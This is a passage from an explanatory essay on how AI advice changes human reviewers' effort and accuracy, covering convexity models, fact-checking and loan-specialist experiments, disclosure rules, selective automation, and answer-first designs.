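where *B* is again the reward for a correct decision. With *B* = 1 and λ = 0.455, her target is 90%. She investigates until she is 90% sure, whether she starts at 50% or 80%, and doesn't investigate at all if she starts above 90%. Advice that takes her from 50% to 80% therefore saves her some work and leaves her accuracy at 90%. Advice that takes her to 95% makes her more accurate. No advice can take her below 90%.

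*Human and Machine* also warns that the machine can increase some kinds of mistake, such as false positives. The machine can even make people work harder when they have the least attention to spare, for example under time pressure.

A small constructed example shows both effects. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a busy doctor decides once she is 90% sure of a diagnosis. Without the machine, she is 95% sure that each patient is healthy, so she examines nobody and misses all 50 cases in 1,000. The machine rules out the disease in 900 patients but can't settle the other 100, half of whom have it. The doctor examines those 100 until she is 90% sure about each. She now misses five cases and wrongly diagnoses five healthy people. Her mistakes fall from 50 to 10, but her effort and her false positives both rise from zero. A doctor with more time, who wanted to be 99% sure, would examine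 everyone without the machine, and the machine would more than halve the information she had to gather.

### The convexity test

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, worked out how far this reassurance extends. In their model, the advice arrives first, the reviewer then buys whatever further information is worth its price to her, and finally she acts. Let *G*(μ) be the decision quality she achieves when she starts from belief μ, which gives a probability for each possible state. Advice replaces her original belief μ₀ with one of several new beliefs μ*ᵧ*, each with probability α*ᵧ*. The new beliefs average out to μ₀, because a person who reasons correctly can't expect advice to push her in a particular direction. Advice does no harm to her decisions on average if

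Σ α*ᵧ* *G*(μ*ᵧ*) ≥ *G*(μ₀).

This holds for all possible advice exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If the graph rises above such a line anywhere, some advice with only two possible messages lowers decision quality for some starting belief. For the reviewer with the 90% target, *G* is convex because it is flat at 0.90 for beliefs between 10% and 90% and rises in a straight line to 1 at either end.

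Chen and colleagues prove that *G* is convex when there are only two states. The proof covers any number of actions, any payoffs and any penalty for investigating that depends on the expected fall in a measure of uncertainty, as entropy penalties do. With two states, beliefs differ only in how likely one of them is, so advice can change how much the reviewer investigates but not which question she investigates.

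The theorem also implies that degrading the advice cannot improve the reviewer's average decision quality in this setting, because less informative advice shifts her beliefs less and *G* is convex.

### Three kinds of patient

The guarantee fails with three states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor must decide whether to treat each patient. Treating has a payoff of 1 if the patient's condition is mild (probability 0.3), −3 if treatment is contraindicated (0.6) and 3 if the condition is severe (0.1). Not treating has a payoff of 0. Each unit of entropy the doctor removes by gathering information reduces the payoff by 1.

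When the doctor decides alone, treating everyone would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2 per patient, so she treats nobody unless she investigates. Finding out for certain whom to treat would take effort equivalent to 0.67 per patient and gain only 0.60. She therefore gathers partial information, which takes effort equivalent to 0.244 and leads her to treat 44% of mild patients, 1% of contraindicated ones and 86% of severe ones. Her decision quality is 0.364, and her welfare after subtracting the effort is 0.120.

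Now an AI flags every severe patient and nobody else. The doctor treats the flagged patients without further investigation. The unflagged patients are mild with probability one third and contraindicated with probability two thirds. Telling them apart for certain would cost 0.64 per patient and gain only 0.33, and Chen and colleagues show that no cheaper, partial check is worthwhile either. So she stops investigating and treats none of the unflagged patients.

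| Per 1,000 patients | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients treated (of 300) | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated patients treated (of 600) | 9 | 0 |
| Severe patients treated (of 100) | 86 | 100 |
| Total payoff from decisions | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of investigating | 244 | 0 |
| Payoff after that cost | 120 | 300 |

The flag was never wrong, and it kept 14 severe patients from going untreated and nine others from harm. But decision quality fell by 17.6%, because 133 mild patients lost a treatment that would have helped them. The share of correct decisions fell from 81% to 70%. The doctor was much better off, but she made the same decisions the flag would have produced without her.

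She stopped because the severe patients had been her main reason to investigate. When her default is not to treat, she starts investigating only if the average of *e*^(payoff from treatment) across her patients exceeds 1. This average was 2.85 before the flag, with severe patients contributing 2.01, and 0.94 among the patients left after it. Chen and colleagues call this a "concentrated shutdown" and show that it still occurs when the numbers change slightly.

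A designer could respond by hiding the flag. If it appeared for a random half of patients, decision quality would be 0.332, and without it, quality would return to 0.364. But an AI that identified all three types would raise quality to 0.600. Giving the exact type for just over a fifth of patients, and the flag for the rest, would be enough to make up for the loss caused by the flag. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

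An employer could also give the doctor a larger stake in her decisions. If her gains and losses from each decision doubled while information cost the same, then by the same calculation her decision quality, measured in the original payoffs, would be about 0.505 with the flag and 0.533 without it. The flag would still do slight harm, but the larger stake improves her decisions far more than hiding the flag does.

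The harm depends on treatment being right for two groups that matter to different degrees. Chen and colleagues also study a reviewer who sorts cases into categories and gains only by choosing the right one. If the effort of gathering information is measured by entropy, advice never lowers decision quality when there are only three categories, or when all categories are equally important, however many there are. It can do so when there are four categories of unequal importance. In their example, correctly identifying a case is worth 30 for each of three urgent categories and 5 for a routine one, and gathering information takes a great deal of effort. The reviewer working alone never chooses "routine", although 62% of cases are. In four cases out of five, the AI's message raises the chance that the case is routine to 70%, and she then chooses "routine" 85% of the time. This draws her attention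 away from distinguishing the urgent categories, but decision quality falls by only 0.6%.

One of their results is harder to apply to real work. When the cost of investigating is based on entropy, advice never lowers the reviewer's own welfare, but with another measure of uncertainty they construct a case in which advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and welfare by 21.1%. This can happen only because the cost of an investigation depends on what she already believes, and the advice makes the same investigation more costly. The effort of concentrating might vary in this way, but a blood test costs the same whatever the doctor believes.

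These examples show that this can happen, but not how often. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record follow-up tests, searches and checks as well as final decisions.

### When a check has one price

Better advice can lower accuracy in Dell'Acqua's hiring model, even though it has only two states, a good candidate or a bad one. The recruiter can either make a fixed effort and learn for certain which the candidate is, or make no effort and learn nothing more. The effort required is the same whether she starts out 50% or 89% sure. In Chen and colleagues' model, a reviewer can gather information gradually and stop when she is sure enough, and the effort required depends on her starting belief.

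In the following hypothetical example, both kinds of reviewer receive the same advice. Each starts out 85% sure that a candidate is good, and the advice makes her either 95% or 75% sure, with equal probability.

| Correct decisions | Whole truth for a fixed 0.10 | Information in parts, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 100% | 90% |
| With advice | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Without advice, the reviewer facing the fixed price gains 0.15 in accuracy by paying 0.10, so she always learns the truth. If the advice makes her 95% sure, checking would gain her only 0.05, so she accepts the remaining errors. The reviewer who buys information in parts usually stops at 90% sure, so reaching 95% is an improvement for her. In the convexity test, the fixed price makes *G* drop suddenly from 1 to 0.90 at the point where checking stops being worthwhile, and a graph with such a drop can't be convex.

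In real work, some checks are usually all-or-nothing, such as phoning a former employer or ordering a biopsy, while others can be extended gradually, such as looking at an X-ray for a few more seconds. Good advice is therefore more likely to lower accuracy where the useful checks are all-or-nothing. Dell'Acqua's recruiters opened applications a piece at a time, which is closer to the gradual kind. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI did no worse than those without one, so the results fit the two-state theorem at least as well as they fit his own model.

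### Advice without reasons

Advice that is easier to understand can also do more harm. Chen and colleagues extend their model to a reviewer who must make an effort to interpret the advice. In one example, decision quality is 3.71 without AI and 3.47 with advice that takes no effort to interpret. If interpretation is difficult enough, the reviewer ignores the advice and quality returns to 3.71, which is no better than giving no advice. At some levels of difficulty in between, quality falls slightly below 3.47, because the reviewer learns less from the advice but still relies on it enough to skip her own investigation.

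*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies a possible benefit of unexplained advice when people do use it. In its model, people form an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. If the two disagree, the AI may have detected something they overlooked, or it may have interpreted the same evidence differently. An interpretable AI shows what it detected and how it weighed it, while an uninterpretable one gives only its recommendation. People always change their answer when the AI shows them something they overlooked, but they defer to its interpretation only if their own is sufficiently worse.

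As a hypothetical example, suppose the reviewer overlooked something in 30% of disagreements, and the AI is right in 90% of those. In the other 70%, the two interpret the evidence differently, and the AI is right only 40% of the time. If she sees the AI's reasons, she can tell which kind of disagreement it is, so she follows the AI in the first group, keeps her own answer in the second, and is right in 69% of disagreements overall. If the reasons are hidden, she can't tell the groups apart and knows only that the AI is right in 55% of disagreements. She therefore follows it every time instead of 30% of the time, and is right in only 55% of disagreements.

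The result can reverse if she can investigate further. Suppose investigating reveals the truth but takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.42. With the reasons hidden, she expects to be wrong 45% of the time, so she investigates and is always right. With the reasons shown, learning the truth is worth only 0.10 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, so she never investigates and her accuracy stays at 69%. She would still prefer to see the reasons, because her payoff after effort is 0.69 with them and 0.58 without. The large gain in accuracy from hiding the reasons also depends on how much effort investigating takes. If it lowered her payoff by between 0.10 and 0.40, she would investigate the second group even with the reasons shown and be right 97% of the time overall.

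Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the reasons for advice can lead reviewers to investigate more and sometimes to make better decisions. Earlier work on explanations suggests the opposite, because an explanation that makes checking easier should lead reviewers to check more. The outcome depends on whether an explanation helps the reviewer check the answer or only makes it look sensible enough to accept.

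They find that hiding the AI's reasons may also help when reviewers worry about their reputation. Skilled reviewers tend to trust their own interpretation, so less skilled ones reject the AI's advice to look skilled, even when the advice is right. If hiding the reasons makes skilled reviewers more willing to follow the AI, following it no longer suggests a lack of skill. Freelancers in Almog's experiments rejected good advice when an evaluator could see them switching, but the experiments did not test whether hiding the AI's reasons would have helped.

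### Working before the advice arrives

Answer-first designs are meant to get reviewers to do their own work before advice can discourage it. Suppose the doctor in the three-patient example had to record a decision before seeing the flag. If she investigated as though no flag were coming, she would find 133 mild patients and 86 severe ones, and the flag would then identify the other 14 severe patients. Decision quality would be at least 0.407, better than the doctor or the flag alone. But a doctor who knows that the flag is coming has no reason to look for severe patients herself, and looking for mild ones is not worth the effort. She would record a guess and wait for the flag, and decision quality would be 0.300, as before.

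The running example, which is constructed, illustrates when this anticipation matters. A correct decision adds 1 to the payoff and a check subtracts 0.10. A check catches 70% of the AI's errors and never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The AI is much more accurate on half the cases than on the other half, and its displayed confidence shows which half a case belongs to. A reviewer who sees the advice first knows which half she is dealing with before deciding whether to check, while one who answers first must decide whether to work on the case without knowing this. Afterwards, she only accepts or rejects the advice.

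| AI accuracy on the two halves | Advice first | Cases she works on | Answer first | Cases she works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 70% | 94.5% | Half | 95.2% | All |
| 98% and 80% | 96.0% | Half | 89.0% | None |

If the AI is right on 98% of the half of cases where it is confident and 70% of the half where it is doubtful, a reviewer who sees its advice first accepts every confident answer and checks the doubtful ones. Her checking raises accuracy on the doubtful half from 70% to 91%. If she has to answer before seeing the advice, she can't tell which half a case belongs to, so she expects the AI to be right 84% of the time. Working on a case is then worth 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.112, which is enough for her to work on every case, and she also catches most of the few errors in the confident half.

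If the AI improves from 70% to 80% on the doubtful half, she expects it to be right 89% of the time. Working on a case is now worth only 0.077, so she enters guesses and accepts whatever the AI recommends. With ordinary advice she would have checked the doubtful cases, so answering first leaves her seven points less accurate. The answer-first team is also six points less accurate than it was with the weaker AI.

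Even where answering first helps, it raises accuracy by only 0.7 points and takes an extra half a check per case, or about 71 extra checks for each extra correct decision. The gain would be larger if the AI's confident answers were less reliable. If 87% of those answers and 70% of the rest were correct, answering first would raise accuracy by about four and a half points, because the reviewer would otherwise accept the confident half, including the 13% that were wrong.

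The gain disappears if checking turns 5% of right answers into wrong ones and the reviewer knows this. With the 98% and 70% halves, working beforehand is then worth only 0.07 to her, so she doesn't do it, and answer first gives 84% accuracy, compared with about 93% for advice first.

All the results in the table also assume that she doesn't reopen cases. If she could check a case after seeing the AI's confidence, she would record a guess first and then check only the doubtful cases, so the two designs would give the same accuracy. This assumption is fairly realistic, since the veterinary radiologists who answered first changed fewer than 1% of their provisional judgments.

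This kind of anticipation is one possible reason why the American radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it caught fewer cancers when they used it.

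## Fact-checkers under five disclosure rules

Chen and colleagues applied the convexity test to an imagined reviewer who reasons perfectly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, applied much the same test to real people, who save effort, overrate themselves and misread probabilities. In July 2024 they measured how well people judged factual statements after seeing an AI's estimate. They used the results to predict how five rules for sharing or hiding that estimate would perform, then tested all five on new participants in September.

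### The curve *V*(*x*)

The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are true. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing *x*. Chen and colleagues calculated their curve *G* from assumptions about payoffs and the effort of investigating, whereas *V* is measured by counting correct answers. *V* therefore already includes any drop in effort and any misuse of the advice, and a designer can use it without knowing which of these affected accuracy.

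Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a batch a probability of 33% and the other half 69%. The designer can show people each figure, or say only that 51% of the batch is true. Accuracy with the figures shown is

½·*V*(0.33) + ½·*V*(0.69),

and accuracy with them hidden is *V*(0.51). If *V* is convex, showing the figures is at least as good as hiding them, for this batch and for any other. No way of blurring the probabilities can then beat full disclosure.

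*V* would have a different shape if clear advice made people stop checking. For example, people might accept the AI's answer whenever its figure is clearly above or below 50%, so that they are right on 67% of the statements marked 33% and 69% of those marked 69%. When they see 51%, they look the statement up and are right 80% of the time. *V* would then have a hump in the middle, and hiding the figures would raise accuracy from 68% to 80%, which would justify withholding advice to protect effort.

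The real participants showed the opposite pattern. They were correct about 67% and 69% of the time at the two outer figures, but only about 62% in the middle. Hiding the figures for such a batch would lower their accuracy by about six percentage points.

All this assumes that accuracy depends only on the average probability people are given, so that seeing "70%" has the same effect as learning that the AI's figure is either 50% or 90%, with equal chances. The assumption fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose someone knows everything the AI knows and is shown "50%" for every statement. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she is right half the time. If the AI is certain about every statement but the designer reveals only that half of them are true, she is always right, because she has the evidence herself. The overlap was small in the fact-checking task, where the correlation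 between unaided judgments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

### Thirty statements each

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults on Prolific each judged 30 statements, drawn at random from nearly 42,000 that annotators had written from Wikipedia text and tables. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its probabilities against the known answers.

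Participants saw the AI's figure next to the statement and moved a slider to give their own probability. Anything above 50% counted as a judgment of "true". The page had a link to a Google search so they could look things up, and they learned the right answer after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probabilities, so they had more reason to try than participants in many of the earlier experiments.

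The fact-checkers were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI was undecided at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they had found information it lacked. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

A formal test found no evidence that *V* wasn't convex (*p* = 0.96). This result doesn't show that hiding advice does harm, which the second stage tested directly.

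### The five rules

In the second stage, 2,000 new people each judged 40 statements, eight under each rule, with the rules in random order. They always saw a calibrated probability, but how specific it was depended on the rule. With the three-level signal, for example, they saw the average probability for the statement's group (low, middle or high). Two of the rules used selective automation.

| Rule | AI decides | People see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds per statement |
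|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | None | The AI's exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| Three-level signal | None | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| No advice | None | 65% every time | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| Selective automation with advice | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's exact figure | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| Selective automation without advice | Below 40% or above 67% | 57% every time | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |

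The accuracy figures cover all statements, including those the AI decided, and the times count those statements as zero.

Hiding the advice from everyone lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points compared with full disclosure (*p* < 0.001). Reducing the advice to three levels made no detectable difference. *V* is close to three joined straight lines, and averaging figures along a straight line loses nothing. The three-level signal may even be slightly better. In each participant's first block, before they had seen any other rule, accuracy was 74.3% with three levels and 72.1% with full disclosure, though that gap could be chance.

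The predictions were accurate, which matters because a designer who trusts *V* can compare rules without running an experiment on each one. The largest error, 1.6 points, was for the rule without advice, probably because the statements the AI finds easy are also somewhat easier for people. The statements that the AI put below 40% were a harder test. Without advice, people were right on 61% of them. The curve predicted that showing people the figure 24% would raise this to 73%, and it did.

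### Less effort, but little lost

People worked less when they had advice. They used outside sources for 63% of statements with full disclosure, compared with 69% without advice, and clicked the Google link for 37%, compared with 42%. Agarwal and colleagues describe the overall fall in effort as 9% to 11%, although the fall in time is closer to 8% by their averages. The effect depended on how sure the AI was. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided.

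This is real effort crowd-out, though it is smaller than the nearly 40% gap in average time between Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% AI and those with the 75% AI. It did not justify withholding advice, because the lost effort had added little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would have been using only their own evidence, with and without the AI's figure on the screen. Seeing the figure lowered this accuracy by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated below 25%, by 0.3 points on those rated above 75%, and by 0.1 points overall. The advice itself added about 12 points on statements rated below 40%. The estimates of accuracy from people's own evidence come from a statistical model that the researchers had not planned in advance, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

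A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. If people had done no work on the batch of statements marked 33% and 69% and just followed the AI, they would have been right 68% of the time. People who saw a figure near 50%, and did look things up, were right only about 62% of the time. So even complete crowd-out would not have made hiding the advice worthwhile for that batch.

That reasoning depends on the participants' own research being weak. Without advice they spent 48 seconds on a statement and were right 68.9% of the time, three and a half points better than calling everything true. A professional with a good archive and an hour to spare might judge most statements correctly, and stopping her from looking would reduce accuracy far more. In the imagined example with the hump, people who looked a statement up were right 80% of the time, which was enough to reverse the result. The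 fact-checking study therefore gives good evidence against withholding advice from people who are poor at checking, but much less evidence about people who are good at it.

### Too sure of their own research

Withholding advice is meant to help people who follow the AI too easily, but these participants overrode too much correct advice on the statements where the AI was confident. Their own probability estimates were too extreme. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

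People can underuse advice because they undervalue the AI or overvalue their own judgment. The formula from the chest X-ray experiment distinguishes the two by weighting the AI's evidence and the person's own separately, and the correct weight for each is 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI's 0.8 and their own 1.6.

For example, suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a participant's own search, taken alone, suggests 30%. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so she should answer "true". With the fact-checkers' weights, she arrives at 44% and answers "false".

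Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Removing only the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7, and giving the AI's advice its proper weight would have raised it by 0.1. They suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

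A designer might try to correct for overconfidence by having the AI exaggerate, rounding its estimated chance that a statement is true up to 100% when it is at least 75%, and down to 0% when it is 32% or less. If people took these figures at face value, accuracy would be about 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% of honest disclosure in the first stage, because rounding hides the differences between the AI's estimates. The 74.7% and 73.3% are calculations, but they give a further reason not to overstate or understate an AI's accuracy.

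### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Selective automation did better than any rule that left every decision to people. When people got advice on the remaining statements, it beat full disclosure by 2.6 points and the AI alone by 1.6, and both differences are statistically clear. It also took people less than half as much time.

An organisation that is allowed to automate some decisions therefore has an alternative to trying to get more work out of reviewers. Under selective automation, the AI decides the cases where it is confident, so reviewers cannot accept those answers unread or wrongly override them.

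On the remaining statements, showing the AI's advice raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was, by design, unsure about all of these statements, and it makes little difference to a person whether the figure is 45% or 60%. The best use of the AI was to let it decide some statements by itself and have people judge the rest without its advice. The chest X-ray experiment suggested the same.

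People who review only the remaining cases need to know how those cases differ from the full set. In this experiment, 65% of all statements were true but only 57% of the remaining ones were, and participants learned the new figure. A reviewer who didn't know that the AI had already removed the obvious cases would judge the rest by the wrong odds.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped participants by their understanding of the instructions, accuracy, effort and overconfidence. Designing separate rules for each group raised predicted accuracy by at most another half a point.

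### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

Another experiment from autumn 2024 supported blurring. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, decide on real past loan applications. Participants earned ten cents each time they approved a loan that had been repaid on time or refused one that had not. An AI trained on the lender's records estimated the chance of repayment. After ten practice cases, everyone decided ten applications in each of five conditions.

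| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The two-level signal with a 50% cut-off beat the exact probability by four points, or about three after adjusting for differences between the applications. It also saved about three seconds per application. With cut-offs of 30% and 70%, results were no better than without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted before the experiment that 50% would work best.

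Blurring can help someone who gives the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant looks weak and will approve him only if the AI estimates at least a 75% chance that he will repay. If she sees that the AI's estimate is 60%, she refuses the loan, and she will be wrong in 60% of such cases. Now suppose she learns only that the estimate is above 50%, and that estimates above 50% average 80%. The more confident cases raise that average above her threshold, so she approves the loan and is right 60% of the time.

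This works only if following the AI is the right choice, as it was here. The AI had all the information in the application and more, and the specialists' own judgment added nothing to its estimate. Alone, the AI would have been right 82% of the time, eight percentage points more than the specialists with the best signal. Automation would therefore be clearly better where it is allowed. But Dreyfuss and Hoong focus on settings where a person must decide, for legal or other reasons, and a clear recommendation looks like a good choice there.

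The fact-checkers knew things that GPT-4o didn't, so pushing them to follow it on every statement would have discarded useful evidence. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out the best rule for a designer who cares only about getting people to agree with the AI. It was a two-level signal with a cut-off at about 52%, almost the same as in the loan experiment. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, although the task, participants and pay also differed.

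Reviewers may also find a blurred signal more acceptable. At the end of the loan experiment, when participants could choose their form of help, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 a two-level signal and 35 no AI at all.

### What about answering first?

None of the five rules made people answer before seeing the AI's figure, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that collecting people's own judgments would add little. When they used a formula to combine each participant's stated probability with the AI's, the combined estimate was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation with advice, which collects no judgments on the automated cases.

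The argument has a gap, because participants stated those probabilities after seeing the AI's. They might have put more or less work into a judgment made beforehand. But advice had only a small effect on the quality of people's own evidence, which suggests that earlier judgments would not have improved the formula much. The researchers could check this with the 16,000 judgments made under the rule without advice, by people who had not seen the AI's individual figures. Even then, a formula that combines two judgments can't show how well a person would revise her own.

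The loan experiment comes closer to a test. In nine tenths of cases, Dreyfuss and Hoong asked specialists for a probability both before and after showing them a second piece of information, usually the AI's signal. In the rest, they asked only afterwards. They report that the timing had no systematic effect on decisions, but with so few cases in the comparison group, they could have missed a modest effect. Stronger evidence is that specialists who saw the exact probability still finished about 12 points below the AI, even though most had already recorded a view of their own.

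### The same people with a newer AI

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, but AI has improved a great deal since. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues asked what would happen if the same people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the *V* curve they measured in 2024.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with full disclosure | Best design | Share of statements left to people |
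|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who had the AI's advice were slightly more accurate than the AI. With the newer model and web search, giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points. The best design still has people judge about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range where people have any advantage, so it is only about 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. In a thousand statements, it would take people roughly an hour and three quarters to judge 139, and four more would be right.

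These figures may understate Sol's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and judged 12 of the official answers wrong or ambiguous. If that share is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%. On the other hand, a model with web access might have found the official answers online, though the researchers doubt this because it still made so many errors.

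The estimate also depends on people responding to the newer AI's figures as they did to GPT-4o's, and no new participants were recruited to test this. The 2024 participants judged short, politically neutral claims for less than an hour, and the AI they saw was unsure about nearly half of them. A reviewer who sees confident, correct figures all day may well stop checking them. That could raise accuracy among people who override too much good advice, at least until the AI is confidently wrong about something important.
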